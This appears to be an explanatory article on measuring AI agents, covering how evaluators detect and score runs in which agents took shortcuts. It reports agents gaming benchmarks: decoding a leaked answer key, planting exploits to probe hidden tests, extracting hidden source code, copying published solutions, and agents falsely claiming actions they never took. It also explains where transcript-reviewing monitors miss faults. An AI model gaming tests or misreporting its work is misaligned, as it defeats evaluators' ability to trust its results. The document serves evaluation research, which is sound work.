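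### Breaking a rule and spoiling a measurement

The rule test is about the agent's conduct, while the other two are about what can be concluded from its score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* warns that ordinary searching, caching or file access can be "fully compliant yet invalidate the measurement". An agent can also break a rule without invalidating the measurement, as these versions of the bug-repair task illustrate.

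| | The pass is evidence of diagnosis | The pass is not evidence of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule broken** | Traces the crash to the faulty rule and rewrites it | Copies the fix from a history that the instructions don't mention |
| **Rule broken** | Does the same, but also corrects a typo in an off-limits test file | Goes online, against instructions, and copies the project's fix |

The agent that corrected the typo showed that it can diagnose a fault, but also that it doesn't always follow instructions, which could be a good reason not to give it access to a company's code. An evaluator who cancelled its pass, or recorded the pass without noting the broken instruction, would leave out one of these findings.

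The agent that copied from the history presents the opposite problem. It didn't disobey, but its pass is almost no evidence that it can do the diagnosis. Whoever built the environment is mostly at fault. Gray Swan's cheating rates combine both problems, so readers can't tell from a rate alone which one a model has.

### Five hard cases

Each of the following methods is legitimate for one claim and a shortcut for another.

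| Method | Legitimate if the claim is that the agent can | A shortcut if the claim is that the agent can |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a fix from a repository's history | Carry fixes over to older versions of a program | Diagnose faults that nobody has fixed |
| Submitting a published sorting network | Supply the best known design | Discover good designs |
| Storing results in a timed task | Answer repeated requests quickly | Compute new results quickly |
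| Using a calculator in a mathematics exam | Set up and solve practical problems | Do arithmetic unaided |
| Recalling a solution from training | Apply established knowledge | Solve unfamiliar problems |

Programmers often read a repository's history to find out when a fault appeared and what the code's author was trying to do. An agent that does this is using information that would also be available for a new bug, except for the later commits. A removal test that deletes the whole history would therefore be too drastic, because it would also take away a normal aid to diagnosis.

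An engineer who needed a sorting network would be right to use the published one, as the agent did in the AutoLab task. But if the claim is that the agent can discover a network itself, the removal test is hard to carry out, because the agent may have memorised the published one, and blocking the web would not change that. It would be easier to set a new task, in which the evaluator could forbid enough comparisons that no published network fits and see whether the agent can still design one.

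Suppose a calculation takes 10 milliseconds and looking up a stored result takes 0.01. If 90% of requests repeat earlier ones, storing results cuts the average time to about one millisecond. If no requests repeat, it saves no time. When a benchmark warms up on the same inputs it then measures, every measured request is a repeat. A fair measurement uses the share of repeats expected in the work the claim is about.

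Calculators can produce wrong results on two of the tests. A student who correctly sets up a compound-interest problem may fail without a calculator because the multiplication is long, so the removal test would wrongly flag the calculator as a shortcut. The fresh-task test can be wrong in the opposite direction. A calculator works on every new sum, so it would look like a legitimate method even on a test of mental arithmetic. To support a claim about unaided performance, the fresh tasks must also be done unaided. The same applies when an agent runs code for a calculation the model is supposed to do itself.

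**Recall from training.** Evaluators can't easily enforce an instruction not to remember something or remove a memory from a model, and the trajectory may not show that recall took place. Much of expertise is also recall. A programmer who recognises a leap-year fault because they have seen others is using a skill that a team would want. But remembering the text of the patch for one task won't help with the next leap-year fault. Fresh tasks can separate these two kinds of memory if they aren't close copies of the old ones.

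### New puzzles for a public benchmark

ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that test simple concepts such as "inside and outside", shows how an evaluator might carry out the fresh-task test. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles have been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen them in training.

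In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a puzzle generator and used it to make 1,600 new puzzles. People reviewed every puzzle and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Each puzzle has ten test grids, which makes it harder for a solver to succeed with a rule that happens to fit only one. The best of eight open-weight reasoning models got about 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

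If a model either had the right rule or always failed, the two figures would be about equal. The gap suggests that models often found rules that worked for some grids and not others. Careless errors could also explain part of the gap, because a model that knows the rule but gets one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The results are also weak evidence about the strongest current models, since Mondorf and colleagues deliberately tested only models with downloadable weights.

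### Right answers from unintended rules

Another way to investigate a correct answer is to ask for the rule behind it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to give both the output grid and a rule in words on 480 ConceptARC tasks. They classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong, and compared the results with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

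One task asks for the colour in the middle of the input, and a person wrote essentially that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 received the colours as numbers, and its rule was to take the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right grid, but only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. For example, if the input is 3, 5, 8, the middle number is also the second smallest, so Claude's rule correctly returns 5. If the input were 3, 9, 8, the rule would return 8 instead of 9.

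OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right in the main text-based comparison, against 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of people's.

The unintended rules fit the examples, so Beger and colleagues don't regard them as errors. The rules would be legitimate if the claim were that a model can find some pattern in a set of grids. But the benchmark is meant to test humanlike abstraction, and a rule that depends on arbitrary colour numbers doesn't require such abstraction.

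With images instead of numbers, the outcome check underestimated the models' understanding rather than overestimating it. Given software tools, o3 produced the right grid on 29% of the tasks but stated the intended rule on 40%. Gemini got only 6% of the grids right and stated the intended rule on 24%. The models sometimes understood what to do but couldn't produce the grid, partly because they had trouble reading its size from an image.

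There are several reasons to treat the comparison with people cautiously:

- About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but it shows how much depends on the missing data.
- People saw coloured images, so they could not have used the colour numbers. Nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts with the numerical version.
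- A stated rule may not be the one the model used. The output matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that the researchers examined, but a model could also find an answer first and then write a rule to fit it.

The classifications also varied between runs. When each model attempted 48 tasks three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of the eligible cases. The results are therefore better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solves any particular task.

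### Finding the answer key

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that agents must answer by searching the web for hard-to-find facts. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detector flagged 11 questions that a group of Claude agents had answered correctly through "unintended solutions", using leaked benchmark material.

In a case described by The Decoder, a model suspected that its question came from a benchmark. It compared the question with known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then located the protected answers and decoded them. This took persistence, careful inference and some programming, but it isn't evidence that the model could have found the answer through its own research.

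The rule test doesn't settle whether a method is legitimate. Anthropic calls its detector a "cheating detection pipeline", yet describes what the detector found as unintended solutions. Anthropic had blocked some websites, but a blocklist only limits what an agent can reach and isn't an instruction to avoid answer keys elsewhere.

Anthropic also ran a removal test, blocking the leaks and rerunning the 11 questions. The agents got eight right, so they could evidently answer most of these questions without the leaks, but the original runs still aren't evidence of browsing skill. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%, so the result doesn't depend much on how Anthropic handled these answers.

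The fresh-task test shows most clearly that the method was a shortcut. When someone asks an agent to trace an obscure fact, there is usually no encrypted answer key online, so the method would be useless to them. It might well work on another published benchmark, however. The run therefore shows that the model can recognise a test and obtain its answers. This matters to people who design tests, but it is not evidence of the skill that BrowseComp was built to measure.

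### A network without a planned way in

An agent can also demonstrate the intended capability by a route that nobody intended. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which agents try to carry out a cyberattack. The institute had planted a weakness for the agent to find in an earlier test of this kind, but did not do so here. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to test whether models could discover and exploit an attack path on their own. Finding a route was the skill being tested, so an unplanned one counts as a success.

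The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated technical fault. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses about its defences, tested them and built their own tools. This process is good evidence that they did more than follow a known method.

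However, a setup error gave the agents more access than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 reports that they effectively started with an attacker's foothold in the network. The results are therefore evidence that the models can get from a foothold to control of this network, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

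None of this implies that the agents broke a rule, since they were instructed to compromise the network and used the access it gave them. The removal test would be to correct the error and run the agents again. Without that test, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures provide partial evidence. If Sol had the same extra access, as the reports suggest, the error alone wasn't enough for success, though even the stronger models may have needed it.

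The institute set out to test a network whose design experts had reviewed, but it introduced the configuration error by accident when it built the simulation. A successful attack that depended on the error would be weaker evidence about whether the reviewed design could keep the models out. One could argue that such an attack should still count, because real networks contain configuration errors too and exploiting them is part of an attacker's skill. That argument is fair if the claim is about company networks in general and errors like this one are common in them.

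Other features of the test limit the claim but don't provide a shortcut. Zorz notes that no security team was watching or responding, that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users, and that one of the usual Windows protections was off. These are mostly cases of construct underrepresentation, because the test leaves out difficulties an attacker might face elsewhere. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results show what the models can do, not how the public versions would respond to the same requests.

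For the next version of Zero Energy, the institute plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold. Comparing the two groups should show how much the extra access mattered.

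## Ways of scoring the process

To decide whether an agent took a shortcut, an evaluator has to find out which method it used. Test developers have long gathered evidence about the methods people use, mostly to check whether a test works as intended. Evaluators of agents also use such evidence to score individual runs. They can cancel a pass if the run broke a requirement, give credit for intermediate steps, have people or models review the transcripts, or run fixed checks on the recorded actions.

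### Evidence about response processes

The standard US guidance on testing is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the national associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). Padilla and Benítez explain in *Validity evidence based on response processes* (2014) that the 1999 edition was the first to treat response processes as a separate source of validity evidence. This is evidence about whether what examinees do when they answer fits the construct.

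Developers can ask examinees to think aloud, question them afterwards, or record their drafts, eye movements and response times. The developers of a Massachusetts mathematics and reading test for adults used response times alone to reject the possibility that some examinees were guessing without reading the questions, making little effort or running out of time. Such studies are rare; in one review that Padilla and Benítez cite, only 1.8% of papers on test validity had examined response processes.

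Using the same evidence to set scores is a newer idea. Zumbo, Maddox and Care note in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments* that researchers originally studied response processes to support inferences from scores, not to produce the scores. Now that computers record keystrokes, clicks and timing, test designers increasingly use these records to inform or modify scores. Zumbo and colleagues argue that this use needs its own validation, because process data can also contain construct-irrelevant variance or leave out part of the construct. For example, a slow answer may reflect a disability rather than a lack of knowledge.

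The *Standards* apply the same idea to graders. If a score depends on a grader's judgement, there should be evidence that the grader applies the intended criteria. Language models that grade trajectories need the same scrutiny.

### Gates

A gate cancels a pass when the trajectory breaks a stated requirement. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) presents one for the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. It includes four checks for consistency between what an agent saw, said and did.

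| Check | What it compares | Example of a violation | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Tool results and what the agent said about them | Gives an 11 p.m. departure as 5 p.m. | Capability |
| Policy faithfulness | The written policy and what the agent said about it | Invents a 48-hour free cancellation window | Capability |
| Policy compliance | The written policy and what the agent did | Charges a gift card without asking after another payment fails | Conduct |
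| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did and what it did | Agrees to transfer a customer but never does | Either |

The gate also requires the agent to respect the customer's stated wishes and to answer every direct question. Each of the six conditions is scored 0 or 1, and the scores are multiplied by the original result, so a single 0 turns a pass into a fail.

Cao and colleagues gave three models four attempts each at every task. The models are no longer current, so the rates are more useful for understanding the gate than for judging today's agents.

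| Model and domain | Passed | Passed and cleared the gate | Passes cancelled | Succeeded in all four attempts, before and after gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
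| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

The gate also changed a ranking. Mistral-Large-3 passed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but fewer of its passes survived.

Part of the drop comes from requiring all six conditions at once. GPT-5 met each one in at least 83% of its retail runs, yet about 27% of its passes broke at least one. Adding a condition can lower a gated score but never raise it, so scores from gates with different conditions are not comparable.

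GPT-5 was also the judge that looked for violations. Cao and colleagues read all 131 cancelled passes from the airline tasks and confirmed 124 of them. Some of the other seven involved harmless differences in wording or conversations that ended before the agent could act. But they checked only violations that GPT-5 had reported, so the checks don't show how many it missed or whether it was lenient towards its own runs.

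**Capability and conduct.** Cao and colleagues call every cancelled pass a "corrupt success" and classify the violations by check. The last column of the table of checks is an interpretation that may not fit every case. An agent that breaks a rule because it misread the policy lacks a skill, while one that states the rule correctly and then breaks it has a conduct problem. Both matter to a claim that the agent can serve customers according to the policy.

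The figures of 27% to 78% don't measure how often agents took shortcuts, however, because many of these violations aren't shortcuts. Misstating a departure time, for example, doesn't help an agent make the right change in the database. The pass is still evidence that the agent can find and change a booking, but the outcome check doesn't test the whole job.

In another case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it transferred the case to a human. It passed because the task required only that it look up the account and leave the database unchanged. This violation directly undermines the capability claim, since the agent failed to use the membership status it was meant to check.

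A gate can also penalise an agent for a fault in the benchmark. In one run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also ended the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking. The judge recorded a failure of execution consistency. If the agent had made the booking, it would have failed the outcome check for changing the database. The agent had also tried earlier to transfer the customer, who had refused to be transferred, and this was a separate reason to cancel the pass.

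### Credit for intermediate steps

Step scoring gives an agent partial credit for milestones, which are observable points on the way to a solution. If m<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the agent reaches milestone i and 0 otherwise, the score is:

S = w<sub>1</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>m<sub>n</sub>

Scoring intermediate results, with weights w that add up to 1, can reveal progress that an outcome check misses. Kirgis and colleagues describe a scientific programming benchmark on which some agents wrote tests for their own code. Writing tests was associated with better intermediate results, but the final scores didn't reflect this because so few agents finished a task.

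A milestone should be a step that the capability requires and the likely shortcut skips. In the leap-year task, "edits the right file" is a poor milestone because an agent that copies the official fix also does this. "Identifies the faulty rule before reading any fix" is better. Milestones should also allow different methods. An experienced programmer may see the fault from the error message without reproducing the crash, so reproducing it should carry little weight or be optional.

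The weights below are one possible choice. The third agent diagnoses the fault correctly, but its patch fails a hidden test.

| Milestone | Weight | Diagnosing agent | Copying agent | Near-miss agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the crash | 0.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identifies the faulty rule before reading any fix | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tries other dates | 0.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Passes the hidden tests | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
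| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The copying agent and the near-miss agent both score 0.5, although only the near-miss agent showed that it could diagnose the fault. Changing the weights could separate them, but a weighted sum would still give the copying agent some credit for its patch. If the claim is about diagnosis, identifying the fault should be a requirement. Multiplying the total by the score for that milestone (1 if the agent identified the fault, 0 if it didn't) would reduce the copying agent's score to 0 and leave the near-miss agent's at 0.5.

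Letting credit for other steps offset a failed one makes sense when the question is how much of a job an agent can do. A programmer could finish the near-miss agent's work, so its correct diagnosis has some value even without a working patch. Credit shouldn't offset a failure in the skill that the claim is about, or a serious breach of a rule. For example, credit for a polite answer shouldn't offset exposing a customer's personal data.

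*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks whether an agent answered a question from the right records. It gives between 30% and 50% of the credit for the answer and the rest for the trajectory, then multiplies the total by (1 − v)<sup>2</sup>, where v is the rate of violations across the agent's tool calls. The score falls by 44% if a quarter of the calls break an access rule, and by 75% if half do.

This penalty suits agents that repeatedly overstep their permissions, but it would barely lower the score of an agent that took one decisive shortcut. If the copying agent read the later fix in one of 100 tool calls and committed no other violation, it would lose 2% of its score.

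### Reviewing transcripts

A reviewer can look for shortcuts that nobody wrote a rule against. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated too many models for people to read every transcript, so it uses language models to find suspicious runs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system. Three models review each transcript with:

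- a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude and an "other" category;
- the instructions, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the results of those calls;
- the original score and the intended solution, such as the official patch for a bug.

Each reviewer reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It separately flags cheating that led directly to a successful solution. CAISI averages the confidence scores and counts a detection if the average is at least 5. Two low scores can therefore outweigh a high one, as with scores of 9, 3 and 2, which average about 4.7.

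According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the first versions of the reviewers were deliberately too strict. Some flagged every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged runs and refined the rubric, paying particular attention to cases where the models disagreed. Early reviewers also had trouble telling whether the agent had succeeded, and mistook legitimate solutions for cheating. Giving them the score and the intended solution helped with both problems.

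Clearer instructions to the agents also reduced false alarms. On one cybersecurity benchmark, CAISI had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, though it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. The new rule allows that download but forbids looking up detailed analyses or working attacks. A reviewer can then apply the same rule the agent received.

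Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this kind of work:

1. **Choose a validity target.** The purpose of the review determines which errors matter most. In a search for rare disasters such as deleted databases, people can easily check a few false alarms, so the main aim is to avoid misses. An estimate of how much shortcuts raise a score has to keep both errors low.
2. **Check that the log is complete enough.** A reviewer can't tell whether reading the commit history broke a rule without seeing the full instructions.
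3. **Validate the labels.** The evaluator writes a rubric and compares the resulting labels with people's judgements, preferably on runs that played no part in refining the rubric.
4. **Relate the labels to outcomes.** If almost all shortcuts occur in failed runs, they can't have raised the score much.

Suppose 80% of runs that open later commits pass, compared with 50% of other runs. The ratio of the pass rates is 1.6, but this doesn't show that opening the commits caused the extra passes, because agents might open them more often on tasks that are easy anyway. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment, such as rerunning the tasks without the later commits.

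The researchers' own review of τ-bench Airline shows why people should check a model's labels. They had found 25 faulty tasks by hand. GPT-5 flagged 23 of these, but also 12 tasks they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24, along with nine they considered sound. Counting only the tasks that both models flagged would not have solved the problem, because the researchers considered at least six of those 29 tasks sound.

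### What reviewers miss

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested reviewers on runs with known faults. Mohammadi took runs in which a script correctly handled requests at a simulated customer-support desk and made 300 faulty versions by planting one fault in each, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. The test set also contained 100 clean runs.

In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the clean version. A small model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and this reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi measures detection as the difference between the two rates, which was zero.

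The same model did much better when it could see every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The instructions mattered too. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

The step-checking reviewer often failed to check the agent's reply. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but then added an invented statement, such as a claim that it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The reviewer caught only nine of these, eight of which contained the same sentence about a voucher. Reviewing each run three times and taking a majority vote brought no measurable improvement, because the model usually missed the same faults each time.

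Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones. Mohammadi had a model handle 60 requests, and fixed rules identified 13 runs in which it stopped too early. The step-checking reviewer flagged only six of those runs, though it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. Stronger reviewers may do better on all these tests, but no reviewer can detect a fault that changes nothing in the material it reads.

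### Fixed checks on recorded actions

A program can check some requirements without a reviewer's judgement. GroundEval uses a contract that specifies which records an agent must check, which it may use, and the date after which records are off limits. Software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it. The program then compares the contract with the agent's recorded searches and the documents it opened.

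Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company. Some asked what an employee could have known on a given date, some asked whether one event caused another, and some asked whether something had failed to happen. For example, to justify an answer that no report exists, the agent has to search the places where the report should be.

An agent was asked whether an employee called Jamie had been involved in creating an internal web page on a certain day. It said no and gave a fluent explanation, but it had never opened the page that would have proved it wrong. Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, given only the question and the response, scored the response 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the trajectory 0.273, for a combined score of 0.191.

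This shows that models can overrate a plausible answer when they can't see the records. It doesn't show that the checks catch right answers reached by a shortcut, because the agent's answer was wrong and an ordinary comparison with the correct answer would have failed it too. The other two cases that Flynt describes in detail don't show this either, for the same reason. In one, the agent opened documents that the employee had no permission to read. The program recorded seven violations, but the reported score of 0.230 is exactly 60% of the trajectory score, so the (1 − v)<sup>2</sup> penalty apparently wasn't applied.

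A control test provides the best evidence that questions about whether something happened need process checks. The model's average answer score on these questions was 0.487 without access to any company records and only 0.359 with access. A right answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the agent searched properly.

Fixed checks always give the same result on the same trajectory and contract, so if a score changes between versions of an agent, the grader can't be the cause. But the checks apply only to recorded actions. A contract drafted from one run may also omit anything that run didn't touch, unless a reviewer notices the gap.

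It's usually safer to specify boundaries than a fixed sequence of steps. Mohammadi also tested a program with eight rules, which caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types. An extra rule requiring a set order of tools caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 natural runs that the eight rules had accepted. Some of those runs may have contained real faults, but a required order also penalises agents that take a different but valid route. GroundEval's contracts avoid this by leaving the order open.

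### The two bug-repair agents

The table shows how the two agents in the leap-year task would fare under each method.

| Method | Diagnosing agent | Copying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Pass | Pass |
| Gate with the four consistency checks | Pass | Depends on what it says it did |
| Weighted milestones | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted milestones, with diagnosis required | 1.0 | 0 |
| Review of the bug report and final message only | No fault found | No fault found, if its message reads the same |
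| Review of every step, with later commits in the rubric | No fault found | Unintended solution |
| Fixed check that puts later commits off limits | No violation | Violation |
| Fixed check that doesn't mention commits | No violation | No violation |

Whether the copying agent passes the gate depends on how honestly it reports what it did. The instructions don't mention the commit history, so the agent passes if its final message says it applied a fix from a later commit, because it has broken no rule and made no false statement. If it claims to have traced the fault itself, it fails on execution consistency. The evidence of diagnosis is equally weak in both cases. To detect the shortcut reliably, the gate would need a separate condition about how the agent found the fault.

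Comparing patches with a reference solution could also mislead a reviewer in this task. CAISI's early reviewers sometimes flagged successful solutions that differed from the expected one. The copying agent's patch matches the project's fix exactly, but the diagnosing agent may well have written the rule differently, in which case this filter would flag the wrong agent. A reviewer could instead flag suspiciously close matches, but a leap-year fix may be only one line long and two programmers could easily write the same line, so the sequence of actions before the patch is better evidence.

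The fixed check works only if someone has thought of the later commits. A contract drafted from the diagnosing agent's run probably wouldn't mention them, because that agent never opened the history. A contract drafted from the copying agent's run might list the later commit as evidence the agent should use, until a person corrected it.

A third agent might list the commits to find out when the leap-year code was written, notice the title of the later fix, and then diagnose the fault without opening that commit. A strict check would record a violation, because the agent read something off limits. A reviewer could see that the agent then reproduced the crash and tested the rule, but might be unsure whether the title had helped it find the fault. HackDetect uses a fixed filter to select passages for a model to judge, and that judgment would be uncertain for the same reason. Rerunning the task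 without the later commits would show whether the agent can find the fault without the hint.

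## How to count a run that took a shortcut

An evaluator who finds that a run took a shortcut still has to score the run. The record shows how the agent did with the shortcut, but the evaluator wants to know how it would have done without one. That result is missing, like the answer to a skipped survey question, so any score depends on an assumption about what the result would have been.

### Four rules

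An evaluator can count a run that took a shortcut as a failure, count it as a success, discard it, or remove the shortcut and repeat the run. Suppose two agents each have a 50% chance of passing any task without a shortcut, and each makes 100 runs on tasks with a shortcut that always works. The first agent takes the shortcut only after its own attempt fails, so it passes 50 runs unaided and takes the shortcut in the other 50. The second decides at random before each run whether to take the shortcut, so it takes it in 50 runs and passes 25 of the other 50.

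The right score for both agents is 50%, but none of the rules gives that score for both.

| Rule for shortcut runs | Assumption about these runs without the shortcut | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | All would have failed | 50% | 25% |
| Count as successes | All would have passed | 100% | 75% |
| Discard | They would have passed as often as the other runs | 100% | 50% |
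| Repeat with the shortcut closed | They would have gone as the new runs do | 75% | 50% |

If the evaluator finds every shortcut, counting shortcut runs as failures makes the expected score either correct or too low. Counting shortcut passes as successes usually makes the score too high, though it would be correct for an agent that takes shortcuts only to save time on tasks it could have solved.

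Discarding runs that took a shortcut makes the score too high if the agent takes shortcuts mostly when it would otherwise fail, and too low if it takes them mostly when it would otherwise pass.

Repeating the runs provides evidence instead of a guess, but it gives the first agent a score of 75% because that agent gets a second chance at those 50 runs, which it had already failed before it took the shortcut, and passes about half of them. An evaluator can avoid this bias by repeating every run on the affected tasks, including the ones without a shortcut. Anthropic repeated only the 11 flagged questions on BrowseComp, but these made up less than 1% of the benchmark, so any bias was tiny. A repeat can also go wrong if closing the shortcut removes a legitimate aid, or if the agent finds another shortcut.

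CAISI suggests that evaluators may be able to discard shortcut runs when they are rare, and might automatically mark them as failures when they are common. If five of 1,000 runs pass by taking a shortcut, counting them as successes instead of failures raises the score by half a percentage point. The choice matters much more when shortcuts are common, or when they occur on the few tasks that largely determine the result.

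### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had both problems. METR summarises an agent's performance as a 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs, and the agent may be much faster.

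To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths. The formula in METR (2026) is equivalent to:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks. If it also passes 50% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is 16 hours, but if it passes 75% of them, the curve reaches 50% at 256 hours. Counting a quarter of the 16-hour runs as passes instead of failures can therefore multiply the estimated horizon by 16.

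METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three of the four rules.

| Treatment of shortcut runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
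|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The two higher estimates are therefore extrapolations from much shorter tasks.

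Discarding shortcut runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the middle estimate it produces may be less sensible than it looks. A strong model passes most short tasks whether its horizon is ten hours or 100, so the long ones provide most of the evidence about where its success rate falls to 50%. After METR (2026) revised the suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were estimated to take a human eight hours or more.

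A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. In an earlier result for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to seven when METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks. Removing the five tasks from one research-engineering benchmark accounted for almost all of the drop.

Without the long tasks, the estimate also depends more on the short ones, and better results on those can lower it. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could then fall more steeply. The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, which is another reason not to infer performance on long tasks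 from short ones.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, while the highest counts exploiting tests as skill at software work. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This makes the highest estimate hard to believe, although shortcuts could have inflated some of OpenAI's scores too.

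In November 2026, METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but the rule for counting shortcut runs will still matter if agents take shortcuts on them.

### The lowest and highest possible scores

An evaluator can also report the whole range of scores that the data allow instead of choosing one rule. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) provides the counts needed for this, from tests of 22 models on 23 tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag, usually by exploiting a weakness in a program. The agents could search the web, where people had published solutions to many of the puzzles.

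Each model attempted every task once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. A language model and a pattern-matching program audited every run, and people resolved the remaining disagreements. In the 506 runs where the instructions did not mention cheating, the pass rate was 41.5%, but the solve rate, which counts only passes without a detected shortcut attempt, was 26.1%.

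| Result | No shortcut attempt detected | Shortcut attempt detected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 132 | 78 |
| Failed or ran out of time | 207 | 89 |

The lowest possible score assumes that none of the 167 runs with a shortcut attempt would have passed without it. This gives 132 out of 506, or 26.1%, the same as the solve rate. The highest possible score assumes that all 167 would have passed, which gives 299 out of 506, or 59.1%. This is higher than the pass rate of 41.5%, which counts the 89 failed shortcut runs as failures. Some of those agents might have solved the puzzle if they had not spent part of their 30-minute limit looking for a published solution. Discarding all 167 runs gives 132 out of 339, or 38.9%.

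The range is 33 percentage points wide, equal to the share of runs with a shortcut attempt. The true figure probably lies between the two ends, but finding it would require knowing why the agents took shortcuts. Two runs that Kouremetis and colleagues describe loosely resemble the two agents in the earlier example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on one puzzle for more than 200 messages before it searched for a solution. Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages on another, said it was a known competition puzzle, and downloaded the organisers' solution. Sonnet seems to have run out of ideas, but Opus might have succeeded if it had kept working.

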